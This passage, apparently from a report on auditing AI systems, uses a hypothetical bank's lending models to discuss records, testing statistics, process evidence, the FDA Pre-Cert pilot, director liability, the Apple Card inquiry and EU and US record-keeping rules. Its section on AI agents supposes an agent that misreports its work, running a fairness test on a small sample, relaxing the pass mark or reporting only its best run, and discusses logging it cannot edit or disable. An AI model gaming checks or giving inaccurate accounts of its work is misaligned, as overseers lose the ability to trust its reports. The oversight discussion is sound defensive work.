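What a replay proves depends on what the auditor repeats. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of systems that learn by trial and error, reports that its stored record could be regenerated exactly. It warns that this does not show that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

Replay also requires the developer to hand over data and weights, which the bank's supplier might refuse to do. Attestation keeps them secret but requires trust in the hardware and in whoever has physical control of it. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both problems. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

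### What true records leave open

None of these tools can verify that a judgement was sound. They might confirm that the bank's bias test took place on the stated date, with the right model and data, and gave the stated result. But the test would still leave out the women the bank had refused in the past, and a director would still not know whether the chief risk officer should have accepted a three-point gap between men and women.

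*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) shows that sound records can document an unreliable measurement. It reports two experiments that used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers fixed their plan in advance, hashed every request and response, and sealed their files. They found no defect in the records of either experiment, but both experiments failed the reliability test they had set beforehand.

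The tools also cannot reveal a test that nobody logged. If the bank's analysts ran five bias tests on a laptop and logged only the best result, the chain would be intact, the signature valid and the result repeatable. The bank could make this harder by giving its auditor a list of planned tests in advance, so that the auditor would notice a missing result. The auditor could also compare the bank's computing time with the runs in the log. Neither check would catch a quick, unplanned test on a spare machine. Interviews might be the best chance of finding such a test, because a colleague may remember it.

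### Records of work by AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and editing files themselves, and they now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Suppose the bank asks an agent to correct how the payslip reader handles weekly pay. When the agent finishes, it writes a summary saying that it changed two files, ran the fairness test and found no problems.

This summary is a self-declaration, and it is weaker than a manager's because the agent will not lose its job if the summary is false. A log that other software captures automatically is stronger evidence. It can include each command, each changed file and the exact output of the test. A reviewer should believe the log over the summary if the log shows that the agent ran the fairness test on 200 loans instead of 20,000, or relaxed the pass mark before running it.

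The logging software in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* is a good model for keeping records that can be checked, although it had a different purpose. It made an entry before and after every request, with the time, the raw response and the number of retries. The first entry remains even if the request fails. If an agent ran a test four times and reported only the last result, the other three runs would still be in the log.

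The log loses this advantage if the agent can edit it or switch it off. The bank should run the logging software under an account that the agent cannot use. It should also deposit hashes outside the firm much more often than once a month, since an agent can make many changes in an hour. At the speeds Nakrani measured, logging is fast enough for the bank to record every action.

Agents and people also need separate signing keys. If an agent can sign with the chief risk officer's key, the signature is no longer evidence that a person approved the change. Ojewale and colleagues propose audit trails that link each technical change to whoever authorised it, which matters more when no human wrote the code.

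Automatic logs are less useful for finding out why an agent did something. The bank's log might record that the agent deleted a check on weekly pay, but not why. The agent can offer an explanation, which may help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer should test it against the commands and the code before relying on it.

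## How much a good process says about the system it produced

Suppose that every record in the bank's files is true and complete, and that competent staff chose the data, tested the scoring model, argued about the results and signed only what they had read. If a director concludes from this that the model is probably acceptable, the conclusion rests on the assumption that good practice usually produces good systems, and the director may have no evidence of how often it does. Engineers who work on software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have argued about this inference for decades, mainly because testing alone often cannot show whether their systems are safe enough.

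### What testing can show

When a test produces no failures at all, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. After n patients without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30. The formula comes from the same calculation as the auditor's 59 sign-offs. It finds the failure rate, p, at which n clean results in a row would have only a 5% chance:

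(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 59 sign-offs it gives 5.1%, very close to the exact figure of 4.95%.

If the bank runs its payslip reader on 3,000 payslips and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. That might be good enough for payslips, since an applicant can complain and a clerk can correct the figure. To show an error rate below one in a million, the bank would need about three million payslips without a mistake. It would also need to know the correct income on each, which would take one clerk almost 28 years to work out at a minute per payslip. If the payslip reader made a single mistake, the bank would need about 4.7 million payslips.

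The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the software stays the same. Testing three thousand payslips from people with monthly salaries would not show how well the software handles weekly pay. If the supplier releases an update, the earlier results apply to software the bank no longer uses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that statistical evaluations of software often make unwarranted assumptions and so predict failure rates that are too low.

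Aircraft makers face a much harder version of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. On their analysis, someone who began with no opinion about the software and then saw it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without a failure. To expect a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without one. One copy of the software would take about 114,000 years to run for that long, and 1,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years.

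Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers corrected it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults may cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the developers may have to run the software for a long time before they can be confident that it did not.

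### What process evidence can add

Knowing how a system was built can give reasons to trust it in conditions that nobody tested. Suppose none of the bank's test payslips includes a tax refund. If the records show that the developers listed every kind of entry a payslip can contain, decided how the software should treat each one, and had a colleague check the code against the list, the director has some reason to expect the software to handle refunds correctly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that keeping a design simple and changing a trusted design in small steps provide similar support.

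Assessors also need process evidence to interpret test results. A result of "3,000 payslips, no mistakes" means little if the developers chose the payslips after seeing which ones the software could read. It means nothing for the bank's customers if the bank then installed a different version. An assessor can rule out these possibilities only by finding out how the developers chose the payslips and which version the bank installed.

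The best evidence that strict processes produce safe systems may come from railways. Several safety standards define four safety integrity levels, each with a target range for the rate of dangerous failures. At level 4, the strictest, the range is one to ten per billion hours of continuous operation. Because nobody can test software for that long before it goes into use, the standards prescribe more rigorous development methods at higher levels.

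Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, checked whether level 4 signalling equipment had performed as well as the standards imply. Short estimated from manufacturers' figures and other public data that four types of signal interlocking, together with the control units on board trains, had run for about 710 million hours. They had caused no known accidents, but Short cautiously assumed one, which gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. This is less cautious than it looks, because at that rate there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents in that time. The 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 4.2 per billion hours, which is still impressive.

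However, the target applies to dangerous failures, most of which do not lead to accidents. For example, a signal might wrongly show green when no train is near. Short knew of two or three such failures from first-hand accounts and found almost no published data on them. The evidence also included no comparison with less strictly developed equipment, so the low accident rate might be due more to simple designs, experienced staff or other railway safeguards than to the prescribed methods. And the evidence took decades to accumulate, whereas a director has to decide about a new system before anyone has used it.

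### Why careful teams still build bad systems

A team can carry out every step well and still build the wrong thing. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by an expert committee, found that coding errors cause only a tiny proportion of software failures, and that by far the largest group come from mistakes in working out what the software has to do. The bias test that left out women the bank had previously refused was a mistake of this kind. More rigorous coding or another signature would not have helped unless someone had questioned the choice of test cases.

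The evidence that prescribed methods reduce failures is also thin. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, questioned the assumptions behind the standards and looked for evidence that software at the stricter levels carried less risk. McDermid thought the evidence did not support a link between stricter levels and lower failure rates, but did not consider this assessment conclusive. Short's figures cover only level 4, so they do not settle the question. The SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* says that methods can at best be linked to failure rates on average. It calls it an abuse to follow the methods for a level and then claim to have achieved that level's failure rate.

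A lack of evidence for a link does not show that no link exists. The National Research Council's committee complained that there was barely any reliable data on software failures or on which methods prevent them. It also thought that aircraft software probably owed much of its excellent record to the industry's safety culture, and that the main aviation software standard might work mostly by encouraging that culture. If so, a bank that copied the standard's paperwork without the culture might get little benefit.

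There is still little data of this sort for AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents a method that grades process and outcomes separately, and describes each as an incomplete signal of quality. According to the paper, establishing a causal link between the two would take long-term studies in several fields.

A developer's own record might seem a better guide than a general standard. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much it is worth. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is:

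(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A bank whose last ten models all turned out well could therefore be about 92% confident in the eleventh. It would need 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Ten successful scoring models are weak evidence about a payslip reader that uses a language model, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. The bank also has to know that its earlier models succeeded. If success means less than one error in a million, it would have needed about three million error-free tests for each model.

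### Linking process evidence to claims about the product

The National Research Council's committee concluded that a rigorous process is essential for preserving the chain of evidence but "is not per se evidence of dependability". It wanted developers to state precisely what a system would do and under what conditions, then support that claim with tests and analysis. Analysis includes mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input. But a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The committee therefore considered extensive testing necessary even for software with a proof of correctness.

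Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate. They propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product, in which process evidence shows why each piece of product evidence is credible.

One example is the software in an air-to-air missile, which must not launch too early. The main argument is that the missile has two differently designed components that guard against early launch, and that engineers have tested and analysed them. A supporting argument about the testing process covers the testers' qualifications, their independence from the designers, whether the test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether the testers ran them on the final code and the intended hardware. The more the main argument depends on a test, the stronger the supporting argument for that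 test has to be.

At the bank, this approach would make the director more selective about records. Proof that the fairness test used the final version of the model supports the claim that the model is fair, while a certificate showing that the analysts took a project management course adds almost nothing.

### Putting numbers on a clean file

Simple probabilities can show how much each kind of evidence might be worth. The figures below are illustrative, and a real assessor would have to estimate the actual values.

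Suppose a director is worried about a specific concern, such as the effect of the bank's past refusals on women. Before seeing any evidence, the director thinks there is a 60% chance that staff handled it properly. The file is clean, meaning that it records the concern as resolved and contains nothing to suggest otherwise. A clean file would appear 95% of the time if staff had handled the concern. It would also appear 50% of the time if they had not, because people sometimes believe that they have fixed a problem when they haven't, or copy last year's wording. The probability that they handled it is now:

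(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.57 / 0.77 ≈ 74%

The file helps only a little, because half of the unresolved concerns would have produced one just like it. If someone independent checks the file against other sources and interviews the staff, that share falls from 50% to 10%, and the probability that staff handled the concern rises to 93%. An outside team could then test the model itself, which would pass 95% of the time if staff had handled the concern and 30% of the time if they had not. A pass would raise the probability to 98%.

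The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary systems.

| Evidence | Concern handled | Concern not handled | Share handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Clean file, unchecked | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| Clean file, independently checked | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| Checked file and a passed product test | 542 | 12 | 98% |

The value of any evidence depends on how often a bad system would also produce it. With these figures, a passed product test without a file would give 83%, which is better than an unchecked file but worse than a checked one. A stricter product test that only 5% of the bad systems could pass would give 97% without a file. The figures therefore don't show whether process or product evidence is better.

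The director's starting probability also matters. If it had been 30%, perhaps because the bank had mishandled similar concerns before, the same checked file and passed test would have raised it to 93% instead of 98%. The 98% also applies to only one concern. If a system raised 20 separate concerns, each with that probability, the chance that staff had handled them all would be only about two in three.

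### When both checks miss the same problem

The last step, from 93% to 98%, assumes that errors in the file check and the product test are independent, which they may not be. If the outside team tests the model on the bank's past borrowers, it will repeat the analysts' mistake and leave out the same women. A model that treats them unfairly might then pass 95% of the time, just like a fair one, and passing the test would leave the probability at 93%.

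Checks can fail together even if the people who carry them out never speak to each other and use different data. Littlewood and Strigini explain why using the example of design diversity, in which separate teams write different versions of the same software in the hope that one will work when another fails. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments found that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also reports clear evidence of some improvement over a single version.

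The same can happen with the 400 systems whose concerns nobody handled. Suppose half of these concerns are easy to spot and half are hard. The file check misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, and the product test misses 5% and 55%. On average, the two checks still miss 10% and 30%. But 38 of the 40 concerns that the file check misses are now hard ones, so the product test misses more of them. About 21 bad systems pass both checks, up from 12, and the director's 98% should be 96%.

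A director can reduce this problem by choosing checks that are likely to fail in different ways. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants, for example, would produce evidence that doesn't depend on the bank's past decisions. Asking a second auditor to read the same file would help much less.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to put some of this inference into practice when regulating medical software. Developers often update such software every few weeks, but US law on medical devices dates largely from 1976, and the agency found the law too slow and rigid for these products. In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot to explore whether it could review each product more lightly by relying partly on an appraisal of the developer. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, a news article for regulatory professionals,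 described the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), describes the three parts of the proposed system. An "excellence appraisal" would examine how the company managed risks, tested its software, controlled changes and so on. A streamlined review would cover the individual product. After launch, the company would monitor how the product performed in real use.

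Only nine companies took part, because federal agencies need special approval before they put identical questions to ten or more organisations. The FDA first tried the approach internally on products it had already reviewed. It then planned to take new products from volunteers, prepare a mock application based on the company's appraisal, and compare it with the normal review. Each product still had to go through the normal review, so the pilot could not put an unsafe one on the market.

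In the pilot, the FDA learned more from data showing that a company's processes worked over time, such as its records of defects and complaints, than from the company's written procedures. Reviewers could work with either a brief statement that a company had passed its appraisal or a full report, but summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

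The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. It could not require participants to supply extra information. It had also limited the pilot to a legal route for new types of device, and any special rules it set for a participant's product would have applied to similar products from every other manufacturer. As a result, few products were available to test.

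The pilot is not good evidence that excellent companies make unsafe products, because the legal problems came first. Nor is it good evidence that they make safe ones, because the FDA assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software and, in its account of the trials, did not report how often the mock applications and normal reviews would have led to the same decision. The agency could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough. It concluded that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, an appraisal could not replace reviews of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity, which it considered especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. It still thought that appraisals could shorten product reviews, because some information about a company applies to everything it makes.

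### Models whose abilities nobody specified

The software-safety debate mostly concerns systems with a defined job, such as keeping two trains apart. The developer of a large language model does not specify everything the model should be able to do, and discovers many of its abilities only after training. This is a basic problem for any claim that the model is dependable. The National Research Council's committee held that "dependable" has no useful meaning until someone states what a system should do and where people will use it.

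This makes test results harder to interpret. The 3/n formula requires a definition of failure and a sample that resembles real use. The bank has both for its payslip reader, but the developer of the underlying model has neither for the full range of uses its customers may try. Three million good answers to medical questions would not give an upper bound on the failure rate for legal ones. Some users will also search for requests that make the model misbehave, and a low failure rate on ordinary requests may be a poor guide to what they will find.

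Process evidence is also weaker for abilities that nobody planned. An assessor of conventional software can trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, but an unplanned ability has no requirement to trace. A developer's records can show how long its staff searched for unexpected abilities and what methods they used, but not that they found them all. A good track record with earlier models is also less reassuring when the developer has built the new model to do things the earlier ones could not.

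One advantage popular models have over aircraft and signals is that they accumulate operating experience very quickly. A model that handles ten million requests a day gets more use in a week than most safety-critical software gets in years. But that experience comes only after release, and it is useful only if somebody notices and reports the failures.

A firm that uses such a model can often make its own claim much narrower. The National Research Council's committee recommended making small, simple components responsible for the most important properties, so that assessors need to examine only a small part of the system closely. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often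 than once in 10,000 demands.

The bank could follow this advice by adding a short program that compares the payslip reader's answer with the total for the year printed on the payslip, and sends any mismatch to a clerk. If the reader makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000, and the program misses fewer than one in 100 of those mistakes, then fewer than one payslip in 100,000 will give the wrong income. To show this directly, the bank would have to test the whole system on 300,000 payslips. Testing the parts separately would take 3,000 payslips for the reader and 300 mistakes for the program, but if the reader makes one mistake in 1,000, collecting 300 real mistakes would also take about 300,000 payslips. The bank could invent mistakes instead, but those may be easier to catch than real ones.

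## What boards, auditors and regulators need to see, and what the law makes firms show

The engineers who tested the bank's payslip reader and the short program that catches its mistakes need to see every payslip and every mismatch. The board needs to know that the combined error rate is probably below one in 100,000, that some of the evidence comes from invented mistakes, and who decided that this was good enough. If directors received the engineers' files instead, they would probably miss the use of invented mistakes, which they ought to debate.

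### Matching the information to the audience

The table is a "transparency matrix" of the kind that the FCA post recommended, filled in for the loan-eligibility system.

| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need to see | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether the bank should go on using the system, and on what terms | Exceptions to the rules, unresolved risks, and who accepted each risk and until when | A statement that the system complies with policy |
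| Internal auditors | Whether the controls are strict enough and staff follow them | Raw records, logs and staff, with freedom to choose their own samples | Files that the developers picked out |
| External auditors | Whether a particular claim by the bank is true | The same raw material for everything the claim covers | Internal audit's conclusions |
| Regulators | Whether the bank has broken the law or is taking unsafe risks | The whole file, and the power to demand data and explanations that are not in it | Whatever the bank offers to send |
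| A refused applicant | Whether to correct a mistake, appeal or apply elsewhere | The main reasons, the data on file, and someone who can change the decision | A general description of the model |
| The public | Whether to deal with the bank, and whether the rules are strict enough | A short, honest summary of the system's purpose, test results and known weaknesses | A 300-page validation report |

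Needs also differ within these groups. The FCA post points out that regulators concerned with a bank's financial soundness may want different information from regulators concerned with how it treats customers. The first would look at the 2.6% default rate, and the second at the gap between men and women. The post also distinguishes between customers as individuals and customers as citizens. A refused applicant wants the £480 figure on their own file, but as a voter the same person might want to know how many people the bank refuses by mistake.

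The board's row is the hardest to get right because somebody has to decide what to leave out. Suppose 12 of the bank's 1,000 model changes went live without approval. A dashboard would show 98.8% compliance. A better report would explain that 11 of the 12 were corrections to wording on a screen and the other was the payslip reader update of 3 March, which led the bank to wrongly refuse 600 people. Staff have reconsidered 540 of those applications, and the head of consumer lending has accepted the delay on the other 60 until the end of June. The report would add that the fairness test still leaves out women the bank refused in the past, and that nobody has formally accepted that risk. The directors can act on this last item, but a dashboard would miss it because it can't be expressed as a percentage.

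Auditors, by contrast, need the raw records, because they cannot draw a random sample, such as the 59 sign-offs, from a summary. There are two kinds of external auditor, which are easy to confuse. The bank may hire one to give an opinion on its fairness claims. Every large bank also has an auditor for its accounts, who will care about a lending model mainly if its estimates feed into the figure for expected losses, so a refused applicant cannot take a clean opinion on the accounts as evidence of fair treatment.

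### Why directors can be liable for not asking

In the United States, directors who never set up a way to receive such reports may be sued for it. The duty comes from the courts of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. In the Caremark case (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them important information. The state's supreme court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter (2006) and said that directors break it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

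In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the court looked for evidence that a company's board had its own system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder obtained the company's board records and used them to argue that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no rule that managers had to pass on warnings. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about them. The company answered that it had followed food safety rules and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because such compliance did not show that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety.

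The bank's directors could make the same mistake. The bank might have a model inventory, a validation team and signed approvals, but its directors might never have arranged to receive reports about them. Two years after Marchand, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

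But shareholders rarely win these cases. They have to show bad faith, so directors who honestly tried to run a reporting system are normally protected, even if the system was mediocre. The courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The doctrine therefore fits a scoring model that unlawfully disadvantages women much better than one that approves too many borrowers who default.

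The second way of breaking the rule could tempt directors to avoid written warnings, since they can't consciously ignore a problem they never heard of. The first way limits that temptation, because a board that arranges to hear nothing has no reporting system, and that also breaks the rule. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior managers have a duty of oversight too. If the bank were a Delaware company, a chief risk officer who knew about the 600 refusals and kept quiet could be liable even if the directors were not.

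### Reasons to keep information back

Ostmann and Dorobantu discuss four reasons for withholding information about an AI system: irrelevant or excessive detail can confuse people and create undue distrust, and disclosure can help people manipulate the system, reveal commercial secrets or expose personal data. They argue that none of these reasons justifies secrecy in general. Each normally applies only to particular information, audiences and uses, and much of what people want to know raises none of these concerns.

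The program that checks the payslip reader illustrates the risk of manipulation. A forger who knew that the program relied on the year's total would make the figures agree, so the bank has a good reason not to describe the check to applicants. That reason doesn't apply to its regulator, and the bank can still tell applicants how to complain and who is accountable for the system.

Records that contain no names can still reveal personal data. Suppose the bank publishes its test results by occupation and postcode, and one group consists of a single vet in a small village. If the table shows that 100% of that group defaulted, the vet's neighbours can tell that the vet defaulted. The bank can fix this by merging small groups, with little loss to the reader. Ostmann and Dorobantu also mention attacks that use a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular person was in its training data. They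 consider these a concern only in limited circumstances, mostly as a reason to withhold details of the system's logic.

Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to judge. The supplier of the payslip reader has an obvious interest in protecting its source code, but it might also claim that its error rates are secret because they are embarrassing. Overload is a weaker reason than the other three, because it justifies putting a short summary first but not refusing the full document to someone who asks for it.

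The main difficulty with the reply is that the firm usually decides which items are sensitive, and it is hardly neutral. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy when the customer asked how the check worked. The court held that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. This allows the secrecy claim to be checked without showing the information to competitors. The court also held that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation for the customer.

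### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card shows how much more a regulator can see than a customer. The inquiry found no breach of fair lending law. On 7 November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share what they acquire during the marriage. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, the bank looked again at both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

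The New York State Department of Financial Services looked for intentional discrimination, such as a lender judging women by a stricter standard, and for apparently neutral policies that produce unequal results. Investigators searched for any policy that set lower credit limits for women and found none. Policy documents rarely reveal the second kind of discrimination, so the investigators also analysed the bank's data on New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

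They used regression analysis, a statistical method that can compare men and women whose other characteristics are alike. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a card, and that the lender approves 90% of people with long credit histories and 50% of people with short ones, whatever their sex. If 600 of the men but only 400 of the women have long histories, the approval rates are:

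Men: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

Women: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

The eight-point gap disappears once the analyst compares people with similar histories. In the real data, the Department likewise found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

The investigators also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, and it could do so every time, citing reasons such as credit score, income, existing debts and missed payments. Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the bank had assessed each spouse separately. In some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, so only that spouse had a record of repaying it.

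This last finding also shows the limits of the method. If couples more often put the husband's name on the mortgage, women will have shorter credit histories for reasons unrelated to how reliably they repay. A regression that compares people with equal histories treats that difference as legitimate, and it generally is legitimate in law. The Department said that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination, and that its findings on one card did not prove that women have equal access to credit.

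The Department was more critical of how the bank had treated its customers. Federal law required lenders to give reasons when they refused credit, but not when they granted it on disappointing terms, so the entrepreneur's wife had no right to an explanation of her low limit. Account holders also had to wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped that rule within days of the complaints, and the Department took this as a sign that it could have reviewed limits sooner. The Department also blamed pressure to launch by a particular date, and thought the bank had been unprepared for a complex model that would surprise people.

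Apple and the bank later published a fuller account of what affects a decision, and in June 2020 they started a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. By the Department's March 2021 report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. These changes disclosed nothing that would have helped a competitor copy the model. The bank had recorded the reasons for each decision from the start but had not arranged for its customer service staff to pass them on.

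The public still cannot check the statistical finding and has to rely on the Department's independence and its access to the data. The Department described its method and conclusion, but did not publish the size of any remaining difference between men and women, the margin of error, or how large a gap it would have treated as a violation. It could have published all three without exposing any applicant's data.

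### The EU's technical file, logs and quality system

New York's investigators had to ask the bank for its records and hope that it had kept them. The European Union's AI Act instead specifies in advance what firms must record. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. If the bank used its own scoring model on customers in the EU, it would have duties both as the "provider" that developed the model and as the "deployer" that uses it.

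The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI covered by EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the start date as 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields advises companies to use the extra time because the obligations have not changed.

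The Act requires three sets of records. The first is a technical file, which the provider must complete before the system goes on the market or into service, then keep up to date. It covers the system's purpose, where the training data came from and how staff selected and cleaned it, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight, and later changes. The provider must also explain the main design choices and the assumptions and trade-offs behind them, which model cards usually leave out. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

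Second, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace faults and monitor how it works in practice. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is short for a lender. Someone refused a loan in January who learns in September that their income was mistyped might find the log gone. Most of the bank's loans also take years to repay or default. Other laws may require a bank to keep its logs for longer, and it would be wise to do so even if they don't.

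The third is a quality management system, a written set of policies covering the firm's design work, testing, data, incident reports, communication with authorities and division of responsibilities. Financial services law already requires banks to have much of this in place, and the Act lets them rely on those arrangements to meet most of the requirement. They still need procedures for managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it after launch and reporting serious incidents.

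Very little of this reaches the public. The provider has to enter the system in an EU database, most of which anyone can read, but the entry contains only details such as the system's purpose, a brief description of how it works, and the provider's declaration that it meets the requirements. The technical file stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. The authority can also get the training and test data, and even the source code if it can't settle the matter by other means. Anyone who receives a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system, such as a rejected applicant, can ask the deployer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

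Before a bank first uses such a system to assess credit, it must also assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority without being asked. This is useful because an authority can only ask for a firm's file if something has brought the firm to its attention.

### Self-assessment and outside review

A high-risk system must be checked against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself, and no outsider has to review anything first. The bank would check its quality management system, examine its technical file, and confirm that it built the system as the file describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not replace these steps.

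Outside review is mainly for systems such as facial identification software and medical devices. A company that makes software to identify people from their faces can assess itself only if it follows approved technical standards in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The notified body examines the quality system and the technical file, and can demand more evidence, run its own tests or refuse a certificate. It then audits the company periodically, and the company must tell it about significant changes. Many medical devices that contain AI already need a notified body under the EU's rules on medical devices.

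The difference between internal and outside review matters most for mistakes that the provider doesn't know about. If the bank's analysts overlooked the women it had refused in the past, an internal review would have the same analysts or their colleagues check the file. An outsider might notice the omission, unless they only repeated the test on the same past borrowers. Outside review also takes time and money, and there may be too few qualified reviewers. New York City law nevertheless requires employers that use hiring software to get a bias audit from an independent auditor.

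Self-assessment under the Act is still stronger than a voluntary promise, because the provider must have a file to support its declaration and signing the declaration makes it legally responsible. A firm that breaks the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false or incomplete information in response to a request. The effect of these fines will depend on how often authorities ask to see a file.

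### Rules for bank models in the US and UK

Bank supervisors asked for records of models long before anyone proposed an AI law. In the US, the main guidance dated from 2011, and banks and their service providers had relied heavily on it, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a much less demanding version. In the UK, the main document is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness.

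| | US guidance of April 2026 | UK statement, in effect since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main firms concerned | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to calculate their required capital with their own models |
| If a bank does not follow it | No criticism from supervisors for that alone | The bank should record the shortcoming and a plan to fix it |
| The bank's scoring model | Covered | Covered |
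| A payslip reader built on a language model | Outside the scope | Probably covered |
| Responsibility | Clear roles within the bank | A named senior manager with overall responsibility |

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that the new American guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG points out that the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance therefore limits supervisors' ability to warn a bank early more than their ability to penalise it later. An examiner who finds that nobody independent has tested a scoring model can no longer criticise the bank for departing from the guidance, and may have to wait until the model does some damage. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring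 models.

The Federal Reserve presents the change as a move to a risk-based approach that draws on 15 years of experience and feedback from the industry. This approach has some merit, because a small bank that tests a minor model every year because the guidance seems to demand it has less time for the model it uses to decide mortgages. But the change also gives more freedom to banks that test too little, and the flexible wording makes it harder for a board to tell whether its bank is one of them.

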